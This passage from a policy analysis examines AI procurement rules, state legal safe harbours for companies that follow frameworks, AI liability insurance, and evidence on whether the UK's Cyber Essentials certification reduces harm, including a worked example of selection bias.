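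The duty to report a replacement is easy to check because the switch happens on a known date. The seven-day duty is much harder to enforce. If the supplier adjusts its model and the benefits assistant's error rate on deadlines rises from 2 per cent to 4, the contractor will only find out by testing the assistant regularly on the same letters. The summaries of the clause mention no requirement to do that. They also give no figure for a "material" increase, so a contractor that noticed the change could argue that two percentage points was too small a rise to report.

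GSA's terms let the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and suspend its use at any time. MeriTalk reports that a system that works in intermediate steps, such as searching for documents before it answers, must give users a summary of the steps it recorded. For example, a caseworker could see which regulation an AI assistant looked up before it gave a deadline. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

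Suppliers had little time to prepare, because the clause took effect three weeks after GSA issued it. In August, the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and for changes to duties it considered unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (PSC, 2026). Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

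### Accuracy and neutrality as contract terms

Other federal rules deal with what language models tell their users. On 11 December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04, which carries out President Trump's Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memorandum requires agencies to put two principles into their contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers in favour of an ideological position. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and they must give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

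The Department of Defense has since told its buyers how to apply the memorandum, according to MeriTalk. Vendors may have to supply an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system, guidance for users and a channel for reporting bad answers. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations and content moderation. A contractor that receives written notice of an apparent violation has 15 business days to respond. The guidance makes these terms material to the contract, so the department has grounds to act if the vendor doesn't correct the problem.

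All of these documents come from the vendor, so they amount to self-attestation. The guidance, as reported, calls for no independent assessor and sets no pass mark. An agency could test truth-seeking fairly well by asking the benefits assistant questions whose answers are in the regulations. Neutrality is harder to assess, because two readers with different politics may disagree about whether a model's summary of the arguments for and against tariffs leans to one side.

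In practice, much depends on users reporting bad answers. Users are likely to notice an opinion they dislike, but they can easily miss a wrong date in a well-written letter. Their reports will probably provide more evidence about the second principle than about the first, even though a wrong date may do the veteran more harm.

GSA's June draft clause contained detailed rules on neutrality. The final version mostly replaced them with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A contractor can make reasonable efforts and still deliver a model that is often wrong. A company that sells the same assistant to the Army and a civilian agency may therefore face two different sets of terms on the same subject, neither of which sets an acceptable error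 rate.

### Testing by GSA and NIST

In 2026 GSA also arranged for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to support USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out different companies' models. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the center will help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests "within real federal workflows". The two agencies also plan guidelines and checklists that others can adopt.

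Testing in real workflows is close to what MEASURE 2.3 describes, and closer than anything in FedRAMP or the GSA clause. For the benefits assistant, the government could run a sample of old letters through several models and have caseworkers grade the drafts. Because the government would do the testing itself, the vendor would not choose an assessor.

A GSA spokesman did not answer FedScoop's questions about how the agency evaluates models now, what scoring scheme it will use and whether it will publish the results. It is also unclear whether the tests will look for the ideological bias that the executive order targets. Unpublished results could still help agencies choose a model, but a city or hospital considering the same model would learn nothing from them. Publishing scores with the model's version, the date and the task would make the tests useful to those buyers without turning the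 scores into a certificate.

### What vendors disclose on a form

Cities and counties have fewer specialists than federal agencies, so many start by asking vendors about their products. In 2023 a group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members. It wrote the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The coalition keeps a public register of completed forms. Vendors generally have to submit one before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

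*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the form works, using 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two reviewers separately scored how much information each gave, from 1 (little or nothing relevant) to 3 (substantive), and then settled their differences. The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

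Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score for this. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, 10 the middle one and seven the top. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 forms gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a figure that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset.

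The interviews help explain these gaps. Many vendors saw the form as advertising, since a potential customer might find their product through the register. They also feared that public records laws would let competitors obtain anything they wrote. Some couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what had gone into that model. Officials wanted evidence about training data and risk, though several people in both groups doubted that agencies had the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers.

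The study measured disclosure, not performance, so a short form doesn't prove that a product is poor. The vendor may have tested carefully and kept the results private. The sample is small and covers only vendors that took part in the coalition. The researchers volunteered in the coalition during the study, which gave them good access but meant they were not fully detached. Even so, more than half the forms give no results, so a city can't use the FactSheets to compare products.

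The findings are more encouraging for certification than for self-disclosure. Most of the vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would help them stand out, and agencies already relied on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough sign of good practice. No comparable certificate covers a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular job. An assessor bound by confidentiality could read test results that a vendor won't publish, and the certificate would reveal only the conclusion. That would ease vendors' fear of competitors, but it wouldn't give a vendor access to another company's training data.

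The coalition is considering its own quality certification, and Kuehnert and colleagues advise against basing it on FactSheet answers alone. Such a certificate would make the vendor's marketing look like an independent judgement. They suggest adding audits, product trials and ways for governments to share their experience as buyers. They still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that humans review every output for bias, an official can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for.

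### Eligibility as an incentive

Requiring a certificate before bidding can be a powerful incentive, as the rush of companies into FedRAMP and CMMC suggests, but its strength depends on how much a company hopes to sell to the government. Suppose a certificate costs $500,000 over three years and a company's profit before that cost is 25% of sales. The company needs $2 million in extra sales over the three years to break even. A large software company with ten federal customers would need an extra $200,000 from each. A company that makes a homework app for teenagers will never sell to a federal agency, so the requirement doesn't affect it, even if the app is harmful.

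A ten-person firm with one prospective federal customer is in a worse position because it has to pay before it knows whether it will win the contract. If its chance is one in four, the contract has to be worth $8 million to justify the expense. This is a realistic worry in this market, since eight of the nine vendor employees whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked for organisations with 50 people or fewer. Small suppliers can cut the cost by running their product on a larger company's FedRAMP-authorised platform and relying on its controls, but they then pay that company rent and depend on its continued approval.

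A largely fixed fee fails Michael Spence's test for a useful signal because it sorts companies by size instead of quality. A careless large company can afford it more easily than a careful start-up. The FactSheet is so easy to complete that careless vendors can get past it too. If the government paid for the testing, as it could under the arrangement between GSA and NIST, price would keep out fewer small firms and weak products would still fail.

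The GSA clause may have some benefits outside government. A model supplier that has built a system for giving federal contractors 30 days' notice could offer the same notice to hospitals and banks at little extra cost. But the clause gives those customers no right to it, and the supplier may charge for it.

Eligibility rules can also make buyers less careful. An official choosing among forty products will naturally start with those that hold an authorisation, and may stop there. The FedRAMP presumption encourages this for security, which is reasonable because the assessors have examined security. But it is a mistake to treat FedRAMP authorisation as a sign that a product gives correct answers. Several officials in the FactSheet study wanted to decide for themselves what was good enough, but they need information to base that decision on.

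A small trial would often be enough to estimate an AI system's error rate. For example, a veterans' office considering an assistant that drafts replies to letters could run 300 old letters through it and have a caseworker compare the drafts with the correct replies. At ten minutes a letter, this would take 50 hours. If one in fifty drafts were wrong on average, the caseworker would find about six errors, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 400. A town of 20,000 people may not be able to spare a caseworker for that long, but it could use the results from a larger city that had bought the same version for similar letters.

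## Legal protection and insurance for companies that follow a framework

Purchasing rules do not affect companies that never sell to the government, but almost any company can be sued, so several states offer careful companies protection in court. This is usually an affirmative defence, which the accused company must raise and prove, here by showing that it followed a recognised framework. States passed such laws for cybersecurity years before anyone proposed them for AI.

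### Ohio's Data Protection Act

Since 2 November 2018, Ohio has offered a legal defence to companies whose customers sue them for poorly protecting records that were then stolen. To use this defence, Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* requires a company to have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme containing administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The programme must also "reasonably" conform to a framework on the state's list.

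The list includes the CSF, SP 800-171, SP 800-53, FedRAMP's assessment framework, the ISO/IEC 27000 family and the CIS Critical Security Controls, a set of safeguards from a non-profit organisation. A company that must follow certain federal rules, such as those on the security of health records, can rely on those rules instead. The payment card industry's standard counts only when combined with a framework from the list.

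How much the programme has to do depends on the company's size, resources and activities, how sensitive its information is and what security tools cost, so a shop with twelve staff doesn't need the same programme as a bank. When a listed framework changes, companies have a year to comply with the new version.

Ohio doesn't require a certificate. The chain could offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as evidence, but the court would still decide whether it had followed its own programme. A company that chose the CSF would have no certificate to offer and would have to rely on its own records as evidence.

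The defence applies only to tort claims (claims for wrongful harm, such as negligence), so a business customer could still sue the chain for breaking a contract. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) lists three large settlements from 2024. The largest, Alphabet's $350 million settlement, ended a securities case, in which Ohio's defence would probably not have helped.

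Ohio's legislature expected the Act to discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others sooner. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because neither Quinn Emanuel's review nor Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), an April survey of state laws, cites a court ruling that applies the Act. A defence that regularly won cases would probably appear in both. One likely reason for the lack of cited rulings is that a company using the defence has to prove facts about its security, which usually means handing over records and paying experts, and many companies would rather settle first.

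Other states have varied both what a company must show and what it gets:

| State | What the company must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | A programme based on a listed framework, or a reasonable one of its own that meets the law's requirements | A defence to claims under Utah law about poor security, and about its response to a breach if it followed its own protocols |
| Connecticut, 2021 | A programme based on a listed framework | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or worse |
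| Iowa, 2023 | A programme based on a listed framework, costing at least its maximum probable loss | A defence to tort claims |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
| Texas, 2025 | Fewer than 250 employees, and a programme based on a recognised framework | No exemplary damages |

Tennessee's law may be the most protective, as Quinn Emanuel suggests, but it gives companies no reason to adopt a framework. Iowa's law requires too much. To qualify for its defence, a company with probable breach losses of $5 million must spend at least $5 million on its security programme, and few companies will do that for a defence they may never use.

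### Statutes that name the AI RMF

Texas has the clearest AI counterpart. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act bans a few practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed.

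HB 149 gives companies that follow the AI RMF narrower protection than its frequent description as a safe harbour suggests. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing (including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review route involves a framework, and it is open to a company that "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The AI RMF itself would presumably count as another recognised framework.

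The Attorney General has to prove the violation, including intent where the ban requires it, and the Act presumes that the company used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise. A company that relies on the defence would normally have to prove that it found the problem itself and substantially complied with the framework.

If a lender's internal review finds that an employee deliberately set up a scoring model to reject applicants from one ethnic group, HB 149 gives the lender a defence against the state's penalty, provided it substantially follows the AI RMF. A rejected applicant can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, because the defence covers only actions under HB 149. HB 149 therefore protects a company much less than Ohio's law, which provides a defence against lawsuits by people whose data was stolen.

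HB 149's reference to the "most recent version" is also a problem. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt to a revised framework, but HB 149 has no such period. Read literally, it could put a company out of compliance on the day NIST publishes a new profile. A court would probably not be so strict, but a grace period would have removed the doubt.

Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, passed in 2024, went further. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In a case brought by the Attorney General, a company had an affirmative defence if it had found and cured the violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The company could instead use another recognised framework if that was at least as strict as the Act. The Act explicitly placed the burden of proof on the company.

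That defence no longer stands as written. Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in 2026, and he describes the recognition of the two frameworks as a feature of the original. Lawmakers had already postponed the Act from February to June 2026. A state can withdraw such a defence after companies have paid to build compliance programmes around it.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act refers to the AI RMF but doesn't give companies a legal defence for following it. The act requires an operator that lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. An operator could cite the framework in its policy and still have no evidence for a court about how well the system works.

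### Independent verification organisations in California

California's SB 813 covers AI assessors and gives the companies they assess some credit in court. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organisation as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. Designation is voluntary, unlike the registration that AB 1405 will require of auditors.

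An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether the companies it assesses have control over it. Those companies may pay the applicant at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

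Since each applicant proposes its own methods, two designated organisations could assess the same chatbot and measure different things. SB 813 names no framework, but the agency must identify and consider existing standards and frameworks when it writes its criteria, and the AI RMF is an obvious candidate. Mondaq expects companies to be able to reuse audits based on the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, but only after checking what those audits left out.

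No company has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq finds the exact meaning of this phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The clause covers the performance of an audit, whatever the audit found. Suppose an auditor warns that the patients' assistant gives dangerous answers about children's doses, and the vendor releases it anyway. The audit would be relevant, and the parents of a poisoned child would want the jury to see the report because it would help their case. A company considering a voluntary audit has to allow for this possibility. Papakonstantinou and colleagues similarly warn that published weaknesses can become a guide for plaintiffs.

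A careful company may gain little from the clause, because a defendant in an ordinary negligence case can already offer evidence that it followed good industry practice. The clause mainly makes it harder for the other side to argue that the jury shouldn't hear about the audit. It also doesn't require the auditor to be a designated organisation, so the extra credit for choosing one is uncertain.

The bill does not make clear which standards count. An earlier version told the state to develop two sets of its own, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. In a letter to lawmakers, BSA, the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the 24 August amendments that removed both sets. The courtroom clause still refers to "a standard identified under this chapter", which now seems to mean whichever existing standards the agency picks.

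### The immunity in the first draft

SB 813 originally offered companies much stronger legal protection. The March 2025 version would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification at the time of the injury would have been an affirmative defence, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

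*Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's April hearing, described this as "near total immunity". The immunity would not have been total because of that exception, but the exception would have made little difference in practice. A developer that rushes a dangerous product to market seldom intends to hurt anyone, and negligence or even recklessness would not have defeated the defence.

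The staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered anything from the fleet's owner or the developer, because the defence protected everyone who used the certified system. The certifier might have lost its designation.

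The analysis also pointed out that certifiers competing for business have a reason to lower their standards, and that a company with a legal shield has less reason to keep looking for new dangers. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take account of good private standards, and that injured people shouldn't lose their case because of a bad one. Business groups opposed the bill too, mostly for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred to build on ISO's work.

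A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate and that independent experts could write strong standards while remaining accountable to the state. That is a good argument for private assessors, but it doesn't show how much a court should defer to them.

At the April hearing, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence that it had not. The presumption covered only developers, so the owner of the self-driving fleet would have lost its protection. The bill's successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was removed when a planned state commission replaced the Attorney General's role. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)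 dates those amendments to January 2026. The bill that reached the governor in September did not include the commission either.

### Whether legal credit goes to the right companies

The argument for giving companies legal credit for testing is that, after something goes wrong, a court can examine test records that a vendor's customers never see. If the law sets out in advance that careful companies will do better in court, vendors benefit from testing even when no customer notices it.

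The objection is that a weak audit could protect a harmful product, and this risk is serious. Suppose a careful vendor has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $10 million lawsuit and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance, so their expected annual losses are $100,000 and $500,000. If both passed the audit, a legal shield that defeats seven claims in ten would save the careful vendor $70,000 a year and the careless one $350,000.

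So the shield is worth five times as much to the company with the worse product. Michael Spence's theory of signals requires the opposite. In the earlier example, an honest audit cost the careful vendor $60,000 and the careless one $250,000, and both would now buy the certificate. A strict audit would make the careless vendor run the tests it used to skip, which would benefit patients. If the audit is lax and costs $100,000, the careless vendor gains $250,000 a year and its software still misses bleeds.

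How far this matters depends on what a statute requires the company to prove:

| Text | What the company relies on | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's 2018 Act | Proof that it followed a suitable programme | Defeats tort claims over a breach |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A certificate in force when the injury happened | Defeats injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 as amended in spring 2025 | The same certificate | The court presumes due care until it sees contrary evidence |
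| SB 813 as enacted | An audit to an identified standard | Evidence that the court weighs with the rest |
| Texas HB 149 | Its own discovery of the violation, plus a framework if it used internal review | Defeats the state's action under the Act |

The objection applies in full only to the first draft of SB 813, where the certificate alone was enough to earn the protection. Under Ohio's wording, a careless vendor with a lax certificate would still have to prove that it had followed its programme, and the other side could question its engineers. But a careful vendor also can't know beforehand whether a jury will agree that it conformed, so it will value the defence at less than $70,000. If a legislature makes the protection more certain, it gives more weight to the auditor's judgment.

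Under Utah's cybersecurity law, according to Quinn Emanuel, a company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat to its data and didn't act on it. A similar rule for AI would exclude the worst cases from protection. The owner of the self-driving fleet, for example, would have had no defence once it noticed the safety problems and didn't act on them, even if the software was certified.

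Ohio's wording would also be hard to apply to the AI RMF. A court can compare a security programme with the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, but the AI RMF sets no sample size for testing. The two hospitals that tested the same scan-reading software, one on forty images and the other on two thousand, could therefore each argue that they reasonably conformed. If the law also took resources into account, as Ohio's does, the hospital that used forty images might win by showing that it had little money. A legislature could avoid this by naming a profile with pass marks for a particular use instead of the whole framework.

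### Insurance as a private reward

An insurer can reward care without any new statute by charging careful companies less. For the same two vendors, an insurer that adds 50% to expected losses to cover its costs and profit should charge the careful one $150,000 a year and the careless one $750,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart is in the same position as the buyer in the market for lemons. If it has equal numbers of each kind, it charges both $450,000, and the careful vendors may decide to go without cover, leaving it with the careless ones.

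A reliable certificate would save the careful vendor $300,000 a year. The careless vendor would want the discount too, but if it got one, the insurer would collect $150,000 from a company that costs it $500,000 on average. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to find out which auditors are lenient. An ordinary certification body has much less reason to, because the company it certifies pays it.

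Cyber insurers already ask about specific safeguards before they sell a policy, and a company that answers falsely can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers could bring the case because it had asked a specific question about multi-factor authentication, and it alleged that the company had overstated its use. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy.

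Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One removes cover for injury, property damage and offences such as defamation, while a narrower one removes cover only for such offences. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The patients' assistant would fall under all of these exclusions if its vendor's insurer adopted them. The scan reader would fall only under Berkley's because it is not generative AI.

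A blanket exclusion removes cover from vendors with excellent test records as well as from those with none. But it creates an opening for specialist insurers, who need some way to choose their clients.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, is trying to fill that gap with AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The company also publishes a crosswalk to the AI RMF, which has the same limits as any other crosswalk. It plans to combine the standard, the audit and the insurance, so that the price of cover depends partly on the audit.

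That plan works best if whoever sets the standard also pays some of the claims. A firm that earns fees on certificates and policies but passes all the losses to other insurers has much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the plants they audited. A buyer who sees such a certificate should ask who bears the loss when the agent fails, and read the policy's exclusions and limit.

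Insurers also need enough claims to tell whether certified clients are safer. An insurer with 200 certified clients and an annual claim rate of 1 per cent would expect about two claims a year, but could easily see none or four by chance. Collecting enough claims would take years, and by then most of those clients would be running different models. Until then, the insurer's underwriters would have to set the discount by judgement.

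Legal protection can also weaken insurers' incentive to promote safety. If the first draft of SB 813 had become law, a certified developer would have owed almost nothing for injuries its product caused, so its insurer would have had little reason to care how safe the product was. Even without such protection, insurers consider only losses that someone claims. If a biased scoring model rejects a loan applicant who never finds out why, the lender's insurer pays nothing and has no reason to raise the premium.

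## Whether certification reduces harm

Contract rules, legal defences and insurance discounts all reward companies for holding a certificate. The public gains only if companies join the scheme, joining changes what they do, and those changes prevent harmful incidents. Governments and researchers have often counted members and sometimes asked about behaviour, but have rarely measured harm.

The best-documented scheme is Cyber Essentials, the British certificate whose award went with a rise in share prices when ISO/IEC 27001's did not. It dates from June 2014 and covers five controls, as DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) explains:

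- firewalls, which let through only the network services a company needs;
- secure configuration, which means setting up devices to do only what their job requires;
- user access control, which limits accounts to authorised people and to the systems they use;
- protection against malicious software;
- security updates, which fix known flaws.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs Cyber Essentials with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). At the basic level, a company fills in a questionnaire, its board signs it off, and a licensed assessor reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

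### Which companies join

Since 2014, central government has required the certificate for contracts that involve handling personal information or supplying certain IT products and services. In DSIT's survey, 35 per cent of certificate holders gave this rule as their main reason for joining, more than gave any other reason. They reported that a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required the certificate.

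*Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 61,430 certificates for the latest year, up 20 per cent. That total counts companies with the Plus certificate twice, because they need the basic one first. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (CyberSmart, 2026), a compliance vendor's analysis of government data, reports 46,245 basic certificates for the year to June 2026. They went to about 52 per cent of large employers, 24 per cent of medium-sized firms, 7.4 per cent of small ones and 1.4 per cent of micro firms, which have fewer than ten staff.

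Contract rules therefore reach large suppliers much better than corner shops. Even if the certificate halved a firm's risk, certifying 1.4 per cent of micro firms would prevent only about 0.7 per cent of their incidents. The scheme may also influence companies outside it, since some follow the controls without paying for a certificate. According to Computer Weekly, the share of businesses in a government survey that reported adhering to Cyber Essentials rose from 23 to 30 per cent in a year, though nobody checks their answers.

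### What the controls can stop

Cyber Essentials began with investigations of real attacks. Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, recalls in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that a forerunner of the NCSC investigated attacks on several large organisations. The investigators judged that at least one of the scheme's five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. They made this judgement in hindsight and from a few cases, so the idea needed a wider test.

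According to DSIT, Such and colleagues analysed 200 vulnerabilities in 2015 that an attacker could exploit over the internet, and found that the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of them. Without the controls, none was mitigated. In 2019 they studied 20 small and medium-sized companies and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one. The controls fully mitigated 69 per cent of these, partly mitigated 29 per cent and left two unmitigated.

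The second result is probably the better guide, since it comes from the systems that companies actually had. Both studies show what the controls can do when they are working, but not how well companies keep them working. Blocking 99 per cent of vulnerabilities also doesn't mean stopping 99 per cent of break-ins, because an attacker can get in through one that remains. The scheme doesn't aim to stop skilled attackers who have chosen a particular victim.

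Nobody has run a comparable test on the AI RMF, which would mean taking 200 known failures of AI systems and working out which ones the framework's subcategories would have prevented. The test would be cheap, and a scheme owner could use the results to decide which subcategories to turn into requirements first.

### Whether certified companies behave differently

Pye Tait Consulting, a research firm, carried out the official evaluation. Between October and December 2023 it surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. It also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders at length.

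Of the certificate holders surveyed, 85 per cent said the scheme had improved their understanding of security risks, and 76 per cent had taken precautions beyond the five controls. But Pye Tait also asked how fully they would have put each control in place if they had never been certified. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2, and the most common answer for every control was 10.

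Taken literally, these answers mean that certification changed very little. The evaluators suggest that respondents may have overestimated what they would have done on their own. That is plausible, but if so, respondents may also have misjudged how much the scheme taught them, and the enthusiastic answers deserve the same doubt.

The interviews suggest how both answers could be partly right. One large company said Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their working life that nobody would otherwise have been watching. Such a company could truthfully say it would have kept most of its computers up to date anyway. But an attacker needs only one neglected machine, so securing the remaining ones could matter much more than the averages imply. This is one anecdote, though, and the evaluators had asked for examples of benefits.

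Only 1.1 per cent of applicants fail, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2025), a brochure for the certification scheme of the same name. This figure is hard to interpret. Companies may be fixing their weaknesses before they apply, in which case the scheme improves security even though few applicants fail. Or the questionnaire may be easy to pass, especially for a company that describes its systems too favourably.

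The survey can't settle whether certification reduces harm. Certification bodies forwarded the invitation to their own clients, so satisfied clients may have been more likely to receive and answer it. For the comparison group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. Pye Tait adjusted the comparison group for size and nation but didn't match the two groups on anything else. It could have surveyed organisations before they were certified and again at least a year later, but chose to compare two groups partly because that was quicker.

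The evaluators also did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and victims may be reluctant to disclose them. But they did ask certificate holders whether they had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers. Eight per cent had, 35 per cent had not, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to say.

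On the day the evaluation came out, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said in a speech published by the UK government that organisations which require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents through them. The evaluation's 8 per cent only weakly supports this, but she may have been thinking of particular companies. One possibility is St James's Place, a financial firm that asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. In the NCSC's brochure, the firm reports a fall of about 80 per cent in security incidents.

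The figure is the company's own, published in promotional material without counts or dates. It is still of interest because the firm asked its whole network to certify. Most comparisons are between businesses that volunteered and those that didn't, and volunteers are likely to be more careful to begin with. But there is no comparison group of similar businesses that weren't asked, so the figure doesn't show how far incidents would have fallen anyway.

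### The claim of 92 per cent fewer insurance claims

The UK government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials reduces harm is an insurance statistic. In the same speech, Clark said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to claim on their insurance, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme's worth. A government press release repeated the figure in February 2026 as proof that the scheme works.

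Anne W attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC, states in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that a UK organisation with a turnover below £20 million is entitled to £25,000 of cover, underwritten by AIG, if it certifies all of its operations. The comparison group seems to be organisations that hold the same policy without the certificate, because DSIT describes an earlier version of the statistic that way.

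At least three figures have been published for how much less likely certified firms are to make an insurance claim. The NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60 per cent less likely to need to claim. Its review for 2023 gave a reduction of 80 per cent, based on claims in 2022, and by October 2024 the figure was 92 per cent. None of these statements gives the number of policies or claims, or mentions adjusting for company size or industry.

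Without the number of claims, nobody can tell how much of the change from 80 to 92 per cent is due to chance. If certified firms would have made 25 claims a year at the other firms' rate, an 80 per cent reduction would mean five claims and a 92 per cent reduction would mean two. Even if the true average stayed at five, there would be two or fewer claims in about one year in eight.

Insurance claims also don't measure incidents directly. A firm that bought a policy remembers that it has one, and may have bought it because it expected trouble. A certified firm gets the cover free and may forget about it, or may have a larger policy elsewhere and claim on that. Some of the certificate holders Pye Tait interviewed already had better cover.

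Other statistics about the same scheme point the opposite way. DSIT cites research by the consultancy Britain Thinks in which 50 per cent of certificate holders reported being targeted in the past year, against 24 per cent of organisations that had never been certified. This is probably because holders notice more attacks, many of which fail, and not because the certificate attracts attackers. If two groups face the same number of attacks, and one notices 80 per cent of them while the other notices 40 per cent, the first will report twice as many.

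Surveys of reported incidents tend to make certified companies look worse than they are, and claims on a free insurance policy may make them look better. A company that conscientiously follows the AI RMF's Measure function will also look worse than it is, because it will find errors in its AI system that a careless competitor never looks for.

Better data may already exist in separate places. In December 2025 a member of parliament asked how many organisations had reported cyber incidents in the past year and how many of those already had Cyber Essentials. The minister replied that the government knows which organisations are certified but has no data on whether they reported an incident, and then cited the 92 per cent figure (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025).

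### How selection can imitate an effect

Even complete and accurate incident counts could mislead, because careful companies are more likely to get certified. Suppose that careful firms have an incident in 1 per cent of years and careless firms in 6 per cent, and that certification makes no difference to either. Suppose also that 80 per cent of certified firms are careful, but only 20 per cent of the rest. With 1,000 firms in each group, a year's incidents would look like this:

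| | Careful firms | Their incidents | Careless firms | Their incidents | Total incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 800 | 8 | 200 | 12 | 20 | 2% |
| Not certified | 200 | 2 | 800 | 48 | 50 | 5% |

The certified firms have 60 per cent fewer incidents, but certification has not prevented any. An official who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the scheme works and make it compulsory. The careless firms would then get certificates too, and the total number of incidents would stay the same.

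The same comparison would exaggerate the effect of a certificate that did work. If certification halved each certified firm's risk, the certified group's rate would drop from 2 to 1 per cent, against 5 per cent for the rest, and certification would appear to cut incidents by 80 per cent.

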